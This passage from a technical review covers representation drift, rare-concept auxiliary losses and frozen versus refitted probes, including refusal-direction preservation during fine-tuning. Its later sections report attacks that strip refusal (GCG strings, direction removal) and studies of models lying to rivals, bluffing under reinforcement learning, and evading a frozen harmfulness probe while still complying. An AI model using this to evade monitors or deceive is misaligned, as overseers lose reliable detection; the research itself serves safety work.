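A pretrained language model may also be less prone to collapse than these networks were. Mildenberger and colleagues measured an average similarity of only 0.086 between images in a pretrained image network, so training would start from vectors that already differ. They didn't test whether this prevents collapse.

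### Class prototypes and preset targets

A training program can add a stand-in for a rare class that is usually missing from the batch. In balanced contrastive learning, Zhu and colleagues add a prototype for each class to every batch. A prototype is a single vector that represents the class. *Long-Tail Learning with Rebalanced Contrastive Loss* (2023) describes the prototype as acting like a real training example when its class is missing. To compute each prototype, Zhu and colleagues train an ordinary classifier at the same time and pass its weight vector for that class through a small network.

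They also average exp(similarity) within each class, including its prototype, and add up these averages in the loss instead of summing over all examples. A class with 200 examples in the batch then counts as much as one represented only by its prototype.

On 100 classes of small images, where the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, a classifier with logit adjustment scored 50.8%, and adding supervised contrastive learning raised this to 52.4%. Adding only the prototypes gave 52.3% and adding only the averaging gave 52.0%, but adding both gave 53.9%. Without averaging, a prototype has little influence because it is one vector among 256 images.

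In the running example, a prototype would give every lone concept example a partner, raising the share of batches with a concept pair from 0.2% to 6.2%. It would also push ordinary text away from the concept in every batch. But the prototype's quality depends on the classifier behind it, which learns about the concept from the same rare examples. This may be one reason balanced contrastive learning fell to 68.5% in the two-class test at 1%.

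Other methods choose the class targets before training. Targeted supervised contrastive learning spaces them evenly, so that a rare class gets as much room as a common one. In the two-class tests, adding preset targets made almost no difference. At a minority share of 1%, limiting each image to three positives scored 75.2%, and adding preset targets to that limit scored 74.6%. Kini and colleagues spaced classes evenly in another way, by setting all negative numbers in the final vectors to zero. The class averages ended up at right angles to one another at every level of imbalance they tried, but on 100 image classes, half of them 100 times rarer than the others, accuracy rose only from 43.5% to 43.8%. Evenly spaced classes evidently don't ensure that the model places new examples of a rare class correctly.

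Preset or stored targets have a clearer advantage when batches are very small. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) gives every training image its own target vector, stored in a table. Each step pulls the images in the batch toward their targets and pushes apart all the targets in the table, including those of images not in the batch. Only the pull trains the encoder. On six sets of 3D medical scans, nearest-neighbour classification accuracy was 63.6% with a batch size of 4 and 62.5% with 64, compared with 49.9% and 53.1% for SimCLR. A supervised version with one target per class beat supervised contrastive learning at every batch size, scoring 82.4% against 74.1% with batches of four 2D images.

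The method also did best when Almpanakis and Kreshuk made half the classes rarer, especially on those classes. They credit the table, which keeps the targets of absent classes apart from the rest. But the table moves only the targets, so the encoder still learns nothing about where to place a rare class until an example of it appears. Their imbalance tests used batches of 64 and reduced whole groups of classes, so they don't show what happens when a single class is absent for hundreds of steps.

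### A loss with a fixed target

Suppose a developer pulls each concept example toward a fixed vector t of length one, using the loss 1 − z · t. The gradient for an example depends only on that example and t. This removes several of the problems of contrastive losses:

- One concept example is enough, so the loss acts in 6.2% of batches instead of 0.2%.
- The result doesn't depend on how many negatives the batch has or how hard they are.
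- Ordinary gradient accumulation gives the correct gradient, if the denominator is right.
- The common class can't cancel the gradient, because it plays no part in the loss.

*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction for image models: a loss that treats each example separately gives a useful gradient at any batch size, while the contrastive gradient is weaker with fewer negatives.

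Rarity still affects this loss through noise, the choice of denominator and the behaviour of Adam.

Contrastive losses also push other examples away from the concept examples, which the fixed target doesn't do. The loss 1 − z · t is lowest when concept examples lie at t, whether or not ordinary text lies there too, so a model could lower it by moving all its hidden states toward t. The main loss discourages this, because predicting the next token requires different hidden states for different texts, but it doesn't specifically keep ordinary text away from t. A developer can add a term that does, such as a penalty on ordinary examples whose similarity to t is above some limit. This term doesn't need concept examples, so it can be used in every batch.

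It is less clear whether the pull and the push need to occur in the same batch. *Towards Building General Purpose Embedding Models for Industry 4.0 Agents* (2025) varied the mix of matching and non-matching pairs in batches of 32. Training did very poorly when batches held only one kind and best when they held equal numbers of both. But those runs also changed the mix of the whole training set. With a fixed target, the gradients of separate batches add up, so alternating between pull and push should do little harm as long as the model changes slowly between concept batches. If the target is a learned prototype, the push moves it too. In the running example, about fifteen updates in a row would then push the prototype away from ordinary text, with no concept example to pull it in the right direction.

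## How far do representations drift between one concept batch and the next?

Over the fifteen or so updates between concept batches, a concept's hidden states can drift from where the auxiliary loss put them. The most direct measurements of such drift come from image retrieval, where researchers wanted to reuse vectors from earlier batches. In that setting, the vectors drifted slowly after the first few thousand steps. How much drift matters for a rare concept depends on whether the movements from successive updates add up or partly cancel.

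### Slow drift and cross-batch memory

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning*, define the drift of an input x at step t, over a gap of Δt steps, as

drift = |f(x; θ_t) − f(x; θ_(t−Δt))|²

Here θ_t is the network's parameters at step t, and f gives the network's final vector, or embedding. Embeddings have length one, so the drift equals 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity). It is 0 if the embedding hasn't moved and 2 if it has rotated 90 degrees.

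They trained an image network from scratch with a contrastive loss on product photographs from online shops, and averaged the drift over a random sample of images. Over gaps of 10 steps, drift was small throughout training. Over gaps of 100 and 1,000 steps, the embeddings changed drastically at first but became fairly stable within about 3,000 steps. Drift slowed much more when the learning rate dropped. A network trained to classify ImageNet photographs showed the same pattern, so slow drift isn't limited to contrastive losses.

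Wang and colleagues also bounded the gradient error that an outdated embedding can cause. Suppose the loss for a pair is the dot product v_i · v_j, and the program replaces v_j with an old version whose squared distance from the current one is less than ε. The squared error in the gradient is then less than C × ε, where C depends on how much v_i changes with the parameters. In their networks C was usually below 1. The bound limits the size of the error but not its direction, so if many stored embeddings have moved the same way, their errors reinforce one another.

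Cross-batch memory begins after 1,000 steps of ordinary training. The program keeps a queue of embeddings from recent batches, adding the current batch at each step and dropping the oldest. It then compares each image in the current batch with everything in the queue. The queue supplied about 1,000 useful negatives per step, where the batch alone supplied fewer than ten. The share of searches whose top result showed the right product rose from 64.0% to 77.8%. On the largest test of vehicle photographs, the equivalent score rose from 70.0% to 92.5%. With the queue, a batch size of 16 scored higher on the product photographs (78.2%) than a batch size of 256 without it (71.7%).

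In one run, the queue held the entire training set of 59,551 images. With 64 images per batch, the oldest embeddings were about 930 steps old, yet the queue still raised the score from 63.9% to 77.4%. Wang and colleagues also refreshed the queue ten times as fast, which made the stored embeddings more recent, but the score stayed at 77.4%.

In the running example, a queue covering the last 1,000 batches would hold about 64 concept examples. A lone concept example would then have dozens of partners, where it usually has none. But the stored vectors receive no gradient, so in a batch with no concept examples, the loss can only push ordinary text away from where concept examples used to be.

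### Correcting outdated embeddings

Ajanthan, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Cross Batch Normalization for Metric Learning*, object that small drifts accumulate, especially when the batch is small compared with the memory. Outdated embeddings can then pull the network in the wrong direction. They also consider the early phase of training, when drift is fastest, the most important.

Their remedy shifts and stretches the stored embeddings to match the current batch. For each coordinate of a stored embedding z, the program computes

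corrected z = (z − memory mean) / (memory standard deviation) × (batch standard deviation) + batch mean

The correction works if training mainly moves and rescales all embeddings together. The program repeats it at every step, so the memory's mean and spread are never more than one update behind.

A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the mean. The adaptive version therefore uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements:

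new estimate = old estimate + K × (batch value − old estimate)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the measurements are noisier, as they are with small batches. With K = 1, the method reduces to the simple version.

The table shows the percentage of searches whose top result was correct, with a batch size of 64. The memory held half the training set for the first two datasets and all of it for the third.

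| Method | Online products | Shop clothing | DeepFashion2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 75.9 | 88.8 | 36.5 |
| Memory, uncorrected | 76.8 | 86.2 | 41.2 |
| Memory, plus the loss within the batch | 79.5 | 90.9 | – |
| Memory, corrected | 80.6 | 91.5 | 45.1 |
| Memory, corrected with Kalman filter | 80.7 | 91.5 | 45.3 |

On shop clothing, the uncorrected memory was worse than no memory. On the other two datasets, its scores varied by almost three points between runs. Part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues arises because their published code added the ordinary loss within the batch, which their paper didn't mention. With that addition (third row), the uncorrected memory came within about a point of the corrected one.

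The correction may work less well for a rare concept. In a batch with no examples of the concept, the mean and spread describe only ordinary text. If the concept's hidden states move differently from the rest, the correction shifts the stored concept vectors by the wrong amount, and the error can't be detected from that batch.

Ajanthan and colleagues also caution against treating low drift as a goal in itself, since a network that doesn't train has zero drift.

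### Drift in language models

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the language model Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. After every 400 training examples, Chopra compared the fine-tuned model's hidden states on held-out text with those of the original model. After 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine similarity was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22 of 26. If the hidden states are rescaled to length one, these are drifts of about 0.008 and 0.08 in Wang and colleagues' measure. Most of the change at layer 22 came in the first 400 examples, after which the similarity was 0.971.

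Finer features changed more than these high similarities indicate. Chopra passed the same hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state with a few directions from a large dictionary. The similarity between the descriptions was only 0.557 at layer 22. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gave similarities of 0.980 for the hidden states and 0.707 for the descriptions. A concept that occupies a small part of the hidden state could therefore change a lot without much affecting the overall similarity.

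Drift also tends to grow with depth in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the overlap between the dictionary features active before and after training fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. The largest change in any single feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found much larger movement in another model, where the similarity between old and new hidden states was 0.987 at layer 1 and 0.489 at layer 28.

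Large drift doesn't have to damage a model. In *DLLM-JEPA* (2026), an auxiliary loss on hidden states increased drift during fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Dream-7B's hidden states moved 1.28 times as far as they did without the loss, but the original model's predictions on other text stayed largely intact.

All four studies measure how far a model has moved from its starting point, and none gives the drift of a rare concept over a gap of 16 steps. Dividing the total distance by the number of steps wouldn't give that drift, because movements in different directions partly cancel.

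### A simple model of drift and correction

The following model is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that each update pushes the concept's mean hidden state a distance d away from its target, always in the same direction. Each concept batch then removes a fraction c of the error. If the error just before a concept batch is e, then (1 − c)e remains afterwards, and the next k updates add kd. The error settles where

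e = (1 − c)e + kd, so e = kd/c

If a concept batch removes half the error, a gap of 16 steps gives an error of 32d. If it removes a tenth, the error is 160d, because much of the drift from earlier gaps remains.

Now suppose that each update moves the mean by the same distance d, but in a random direction. Steps in random directions partly cancel, so the squared distance grows by d² per step. The typical error just before a concept batch is then

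d × √(k / (c(2 − c)))

The table compares the two cases at prevalences of 0.001 and 0.0001, where the mean gaps are 16 and 157 steps.

| Share of error removed, c | Steady push, k = 16 | Random drift, k = 16 | Steady push, k = 157 | Random drift, k = 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32d | 4.6d | 314d | 14d |
| 0.1 | 160d | 9.2d | 1,570d | 29d |

Making the concept ten times rarer multiplies the error by about ten under a steady push, but only by about three under random drift.

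The gaps are also random. In the running example, the longest 1% exceed about 72 steps. This randomness doesn't change the average error under a steady push, but it occasionally produces large errors. With c = 0.5, an average of 16d remains after a concept batch, so a 72-step gap raises the error to about 88d, nearly three times its usual peak. With c = 0.1, the same gap produces a peak of about 216d, compared with the usual 160d. The relative increase is smaller because more error remains after each concept batch.

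Lowering the learning rate slows the drift, as Wang and colleagues observed, but it also weakens the corrections. When the drift is steady in one direction, the drift d and the correction c shrink together, so the error stays the same. When the drift is random, the error falls roughly with the square root of the learning rate.

A stronger correction adds more noise when it relies on a single example. If individual concept examples typically lie a distance s from the concept's mean, pulling the mean by a fraction c of one example's error adds noise of about s × √(c/(2 − c)), which is 0.58s for c = 0.5 and 0.23s for c = 0.1. A developer can therefore limit drift by raising the weight λ, but the mean will then follow the peculiarities of the most recent example.

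The model leaves out any limit on the push. If the main loss favours a particular position for the concept, the push should weaken as the hidden states approach it, so the error can't grow indefinitely.

### Is the drift steady or random?

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found both kinds of change in the same training run. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol had several interchangeable forms, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms. But for orders of magnitude more steps, they continued to give a missing form in the input nearly the same hidden state as its synonyms.

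Luo and colleagues used the learning rate to test whether each change came from a steady push or from random noise. Adam's steps are roughly the size of the learning rate, α, so a steady push moves a parameter by about αt in t steps, while random noise moves it by about α√t. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a steady change happen three times as fast and a random one nine times as fast. The disappearance of the missing forms from the output fit the pattern for a steady push, and the change in the hidden states fit the pattern for random noise.

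Another test used a loss that didn't push down tokens that were already very unlikely. This removed most of the steady push, but the hidden states still drifted at the same speed. Pulling the parameters toward their pretrained values slowed the drift, and a strong enough pull preserved the hidden states for the whole run. Strong weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, made the model lose those hidden states sooner.

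These results favour the random-drift version of the model for a concept that the main loss does not push in a particular direction. But new training data can also push many hidden states in the same direction. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. The answers to questions about the new people all came from one half of the possible answers. The model's recall of old facts with answers in the other half collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined.

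Early in fine-tuning, learning any of the new facts required a similar change, which shifted the hidden states for the old facts together toward the new answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the old facts' output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The model later reversed much of the shared shift as it learned the new facts individually, but changes specific to each old fact kept accumulating and caused the lasting loss.

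They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts. Removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of equal size had no effect. Recall recovered on its own when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when they concerned real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer. There, the common shift remained useful for the new facts, so training never reversed it.

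If an auxiliary loss pulls a concept's representation to a position that makes next-token prediction harder, the main loss will push it back in every batch that affects the same parameters. The choice of target may therefore matter as much as the length of the gaps between concept batches.

### Does drift destroy a concept or only move it?

A probe trained on an earlier version of a model can fail on a concept that the model still represents. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) give the example of shuffling the order of a network's features, which would make its old classifier useless but preserve all the information. They therefore measure forgetting by fitting one linear probe before further training and another after it, then comparing their accuracies. Image networks that seemed to have forgotten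 earlier tasks often lost much less by this measure.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, distinguish features that have moved from features that are lost. They fit a linear map that translates the new hidden states back into the old ones, then look for the original features with a sparse autoencoder trained on the old network. They treat a feature that reappears as having moved. If a feature doesn't reappear, they test whether a new classifier can predict it from the untranslated hidden states, and count it as lost only if that fails completely. In image networks trained on up to ten tasks one after another, they found no completely lost features. But with ordinary training, both translation and prediction worked less well as the number of later tasks grew, which suggests that some information was disappearing.

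Another approach, used in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), measures how far the hidden states for a set of people, places and other entities move on average, and separately how much the distances between them change. If the hidden states move far but the distances between them change little, they have mostly moved together. Also training the model to stay close to its earlier outputs reduced both measures, while the model learned new facts at a similar pace.

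Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into later training, seems to protect features more easily than classifiers. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, found that a small store of old images kept the old classes separable in the network's features, but that the classifier needed a much larger store to use those features correctly. When few images are stored, many boundaries separate them perfectly, but most of these fit the full classes poorly. Networks pretrained on large image collections lost almost no separability even with very little replay.

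They also prove that any nonzero amount of replay preserves some separability in the limit of long training, under a simplified account of how features behave. This is encouraging for rare concepts, but a small store isn't the same as rare exposure. In their experiments with a growing set of classes, balanced sampling put old and new classes in each batch in equal shares, so the network saw a few old images very often. In the running example it would see the concept in one batch out of 16. (How many examples to mix in is a separate question.)

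The theory also shows how weight decay can erase the representation of a class that has disappeared from training. The part of the class's average representation that current classes don't use shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ here is the strength of weight decay. With the settings for one of their networks, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, halving that part would take about 69,000 steps. Over a 16-step gap, weight decay would remove less than 0.02% of it.

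A successful new probe does not prove that the model has kept a concept. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites this objection and adds a test that resets and retrains the network's classifier. The speed of relearning is further evidence of whether a concept was kept. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call an apparent loss "spurious forgetting" if brief retraining on a few old examples can reverse it. Luo and colleagues trained a model on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps of English-only training, but until about step 100 it could recover French immediately when French text returned. After that, its representations of French deteriorated and relearning became much slower.

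In the running example, only about one gap in 600 is longer than 100 steps. This suggests that a concept the model has already learned is more likely to move than to disappear between concept batches, although the 100-step threshold will vary with the model and the learning rate. A developer can check by testing both the original probe and a newly fitted one on held-out labelled examples at intervals. If only the original fails, the concept has probably moved. That is still a failure if the auxiliary loss was meant to keep the concept in a fixed place, because a monitor reading from that place would miss it.

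## Should a probe or concept direction be frozen or refitted as the model changes?

An auxiliary loss on hidden states needs a reference for where the concept lies, usually a probe or a concept direction. A reference that is fitted once and then frozen may stop matching the concept once the hidden states have drifted. One that is refitted moves with the model, so it can't keep the concept's representation from shifting, and it may mostly fit noise when concept examples are scarce. In the few direct comparisons, frozen directions worked better as training targets, but those were short training runs on pretrained models. Frozen probes have a more mixed record as detectors.

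### The noise in a refitted direction

When a concept direction is the difference between the average hidden states of concept and ordinary examples, nearly all the error for a rare concept comes from the concept average. Suppose the true difference has length D, and the concept examples scatter around their mean with total variance s², spread over many dimensions. Two estimates from separate sets of n concept examples then have a cosine similarity of about

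D² / (D² + s²/n)

even if the model hasn't changed at all. With s = 2D, this is 0.20 for one example, 0.71 for ten and 0.97 for 128. In the running example, ten concept examples take about 156 steps to arrive and 128 take 2,000. A direction refitted from the training batches is therefore either noisy or partly out of date.

Estimates of the refusal direction are usually better than that. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tested their stability by resampling, and the cosine similarities stayed above 0.9 in most cases, but they were 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B. A similarity of 0.75 between two checkpoints in those layers could result from sampling noise alone.

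A developer can keep a separate labelled set and run it through the current model at each refit, instead of waiting for the concept to appear in training batches. This requires some extra computation, but reusing the same examples also keeps the sampling error roughly constant, so the direction doesn't change erratically between refits.

### Refusal-direction drift and ProCon

Du and colleagues tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten epochs on harmless data, which consisted of 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the direction from the hidden states at the last token of malicious and benign instructions, and measured its cosine similarity with the original direction at every layer.

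The direction drifted throughout training in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch, perhaps because the loss was still high and the updates were large. The drift tended to grow with depth in the two Llama models. In Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers, though it was also strong in the deeper ones.

Their method, ProCon, freezes the original direction r at each layer. Before fine-tuning, the program records the projection r · h for the hidden state h of every answer token, which measures how far the hidden state extends along the direction. During training it adds the penalty

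sum over layers and answer tokens of |r · h_now − r · h_start|

averaged over the training examples. An ordinary answer token that starts with a projection of −3 should keep a projection of −3. Nothing in the penalty pulls a hidden state toward refusal.

This can protect refusal even when the batch contains no harmful requests. Suppose a simplified layer computes h = Wx, and fine-tuning changes its weights by ΔW. The projection for an input x then changes by r · ΔWx. If that change is zero for ordinary inputs that together cover every direction in the input space, it is zero for every input, including harmful requests. Real models aren't linear, and ordinary text doesn't cover every direction, so some of the features that harmful requests depend on can still change. Du and colleagues also point out that ordinary instructions lie mostly on one side of the refusal direction, which weakens the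 constraint, and that examples from the other side should strengthen it.

The penalty also helps keep its reference direction valid. When Du and colleagues re-estimated the refusal direction after training with ProCon, it was closer to the original than after ordinary fine-tuning, especially in the deeper layers.

### Warm-up and added safety examples

A heavy penalty hindered the new task and the drift was sharpest early on, so Du and colleagues tried applying the penalty, with a weight of 1 or 2, only during a warm-up stage and then fine-tuning without it. The two Llama models needed about four epochs of warm-up and Qwen2 about sixteen. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the training data roughly halved the warm-up required.

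The table gives the average success rate across six sets of attacks, followed by accuracy on reasoning problems, both in percent. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
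| Safety examples only | 35.3 / 66.8 | – | – |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8 / 66.2 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
| Warm-up | 20.5 / 66.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
| Light penalty and safety examples | 17.0 / 66.8 | 12.5 / 76.8 | 21.2 / 75.8 |
| Warm-up and safety examples | 12.9 / 67.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

On Llama 2, the penalty and the safety examples each helped, and they worked best together. This was also true when Du and colleagues mixed in 100 examples of compliance with malicious requests. With those examples included, attacks succeeded 67.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 46.4% with safety examples only, 39.8% with warm-up only and 15.2% with both.

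There is no comparison with safety examples alone for the other two models, and on Llama 3 those examples may account for most of the reduction in the success rate. Adding them to the light penalty cut the rate from 62.7% to 12.5%. Adding them to SWAT, a rival method that shifts early learning to parts of the model where changes do little harm to safety, cut it from 31.4% to 11.0%.

The safety examples made up 5.7% of the combined data, 57 times the prevalence in the running example, so about 98% of batches of 64 would contain at least one. ProCon's best results therefore come from a setting where the concept is rarely missing from a batch. The rows without safety examples are better evidence for the case where the concept is absent altogether.

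Applying the penalty to only the last layer of Llama 2 left attacks succeeding 48.3% of the time, compared with 28.8% when it was applied to all layers. Keeping a very light penalty after the warm-up changed the attack success rate by at most about three percentage points, and sometimes raised it.

### Does the drift cause the loss of refusal?

Du and colleagues conclude that drift in the refusal direction is one of the main causes of the damage, since a penalty that reduces the drift also makes the model safer. But the penalty restricts many hidden states at every layer, so it may also protect features other than the refusal direction. One way to check would be to constrain projections along a random direction instead.

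Comparisons across finished models give the idea less support. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) measured how similar the refusal directions of fine-tuned models were to those of the chat models they came from. Similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 for versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.71 to 0.98 for versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across both groups, similarity was only weakly related to the loss of safety. Some models had almost exactly the original direction but were still clearly less safe.

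Similarity alone can't show whether a direction still controls refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore adds a test that removes the direction from the hidden states and computes

1 − (refusal rate with the direction removed / normal refusal rate)

If a model normally refuses 80% of harmful requests and refuses 8% with the direction removed, the result is (80 − 8) / 80 = 0.9, so refusal depends heavily on that direction. A developer could run this test on both the original direction and a refitted one to find out which the current model uses.

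### Directions updated during training

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tried both a fixed and a changing direction. Their method, DeepRefusal, trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker suppresses its refusal direction. During fine-tuning, the program removes the direction from hidden states by

h′ = h − r(r · h)

where r has length one. It does this at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and the model has to learn to refuse anyway.

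Xie and colleagues settled on a single refusal direction, found in advance and used at every layer. They had tried updating the direction as training went on, but it was very unstable and often failed the two tests for a refusal direction. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful ones.

The table gives attack success rates in percent for three versions of the method on Llama 3 8B.

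| Attack | One fixed direction | Separate direction for each layer | Direction updated during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as a coding task | 0.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Optimised string added to the request (GCG) | 2.0 | 68.0 | 14.0 |
| Harmful opening supplied for the answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 76.2 |
| Original model's refusal direction removed | 0.4 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| Trained model's own refusal direction removed | 0.2 | 77.4 | 75.8 |

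With an updated direction, the model was almost as vulnerable to the last two attacks as a model trained on the same data with no direction removed (76.6% and 77.7%). This is likely because the updated direction often wasn't the refusal direction, so the model got little practice at refusing without it. General knowledge and mathematics scores were nearly the same for all three versions.

Harmful requests made up nearly a third of the roughly 6,500 training examples, so a shortage of them in the data can't explain the instability. This was also an easy test for a fixed direction, because training took only about 400 updates (one pass through the data in batches of 16) and changed only a small set of added parameters. It also didn't work in every case. On Llama 2 7B, 36.9% of attacks still succeeded after the trained model's own refusal direction was removed.

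Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for image networks in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*. They wanted networks to rely on medically relevant features, such as small lesions in photographs of the eye, and to ignore irrelevant marks that happen to accompany a diagnosis. They made a small separate set of images with and without each concept, fitted concept vectors to the network's activations on that set, and added a penalty that pulls the activations for every training image toward the space spanned by these vectors. The main training images need no concept labels, so this penalty has no empty batches either.

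Corbetta and colleagues varied how often they recomputed the concept vectors, from after every epoch to only once at the start. They tested this on 300 artificial images in which squares always had diagonal stripes during training and never did at test time. Computing the vectors once gave the best results, and frequent recomputation made training unstable. They attribute this to the penalty pulling the network toward the current vectors, which changes the network and therefore shifts the next vectors.

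They used the same fixed-vector setting for eye photographs. It reduced the network's reliance on artificial markers, and average accuracy on five outside datasets rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. These networks were pretrained, like the language models in DeepRefusal, and the artificial test used a low learning rate and only 20 passes through 300 images. A vector fitted at the start of training from scratch would probably become outdated much faster, because embeddings change sharply in the first few thousand steps.

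Corbetta and colleagues suggest a moving average of the concept vectors as a compromise. Giving each new estimate a weight of 0.1 reduces the variance of independent noise by a factor of 19, but the average then reflects roughly the last ten estimates. If each estimate used ten new concept examples, those ten estimates would span about 1,560 steps in the running example. With a separate labelled set, the developer could refit more often, so the average would lag less behind the model.

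### The original direction in a fine-tuned model

A model's original refusal direction can still be useful after the model has drifted. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared the Llama 2 7B chat model with a version of it fine-tuned on medical text. For each model, they computed candidate refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then chose the best one using another 32 of each. The best direction came from layer 14 and the last token of the prompt in the original model, and from layer 13 and the fifth token from the end in the medical model.

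They then strengthened each direction in the medical model by editing one layer's weights and attacked the model with optimised strings. The attack succeeded 31% of the time without any edit.

| Direction | Edit at layer 13 | Edit at layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| From the original model | 4% | 20% |
| From the medical model | 25% | 27% |

The combination of the old direction and the new layer worked best. A frozen direction may therefore remain useful even when the layer where it works best has changed. A developer who freezes the direction, layer and token position together could miss this.

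Fine-tuning had made harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart along both the old and new directions, so the old one wasn't better preserved. Chhabra and colleagues found that editing along the old direction mainly affected harmful prompts at the last token, just before the model begins its answer, while editing along the new direction was much less selective. They took the new direction from a different token position, which may explain part of the difference.

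They compared the two directions in only one model but used the original direction to repair five. In a Gemma 2 9B model fine-tuned on finance, the success rate of the same attack fell from 66% to 1%. In a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on law, it fell only from 66% to 43%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.3 percentage points.

### Frozen and refitted probes as detectors

Refitting can change what a probe measures even when the model stays the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed this with a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true answer from the answer the model should give, because the two are always the same. With rivals they are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the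 answer the model should give will rank every case the wrong way round.

Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fifteen versions of the instructions, without changing its weights. A probe was fitted on one version, then frozen and tested on conversations with rivals under the other fourteen, where its AUROC was between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes refitted for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. On one version, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, although both were perfect on new conversations with allies. Someone using only the refitted probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth.

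More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, because the labels themselves are ambiguous. The remedy is to include examples where the candidate meanings differ. Jayabahu also trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. Probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, and probes trained on both had 1.000. The second group had about twice as many training examples, but the result shows that the truth was still readable. (The prompt stated the bit, so the probes may have read a copy of the input instead of anything the model had worked out.)

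Freezing can fail too. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. Probe directions frozen from the first game scored as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma model, while probes refitted to the new game reached 1.000. Jayabahu also cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes had a mean AUC of 0.376 outside the domain they were fitted on, after reinforcement learning that never targeted them.

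Sometimes only the threshold needs refitting. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied reinforcement learning that can teach a model to bluff on problems whose answer it can't derive. A probe fitted on the original model gave positive scores to derivable problems and negative scores to underivable ones. In ten runs where honesty collapsed, the frozen probe's average score for underivable problems rose to between +2 and +13, so the old cutoff of zero misclassified a typical one. Derivable problems averaged between +22 and +27, so a cutoff of 17 would have separated the two averages in every run. On harder problems, where the probe was less accurate to begin with, the frozen probe still had an AUROC of 0.895 to 0.953 in the six runs that collapsed.

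When a penalty applies only above a threshold, a shift in the probe's scores can change which text it penalises. If the scores of ordinary text rise by 10 points, a penalty that was inactive in most batches will start to act on ordinary text in all of them. A developer can correct for this without concept examples by resetting the threshold so that a fixed share of ordinary text, such as 1%, scores above it. Every batch has enough ordinary text for this. But checking that the probe still catches the concept requires labelled concept examples.

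### Training against a frozen readout

The drift discussed so far is a side effect of other training. A loss that uses the probe's score also directly rewards moving the model's hidden states away from what the probe detects. The frozen harmfulness probe described earlier failed this way. Its penalty fell to zero while the model kept complying with harmful requests.

*Drop the Act* (2026) reports a better outcome from using a frozen probe to filter a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The filter was meant to reduce "theatrical" reasoning, which the model writes after it has already settled on an answer. On coding problems, such reasoning became less common, and the probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000 throughout training. The labels came from making the model answer early, so they didn't depend on the probe. The outcomes may differ because a filter only selects among answers, whereas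 the harmfulness penalty acted directly on the hidden states and could push them across the probe's boundary.

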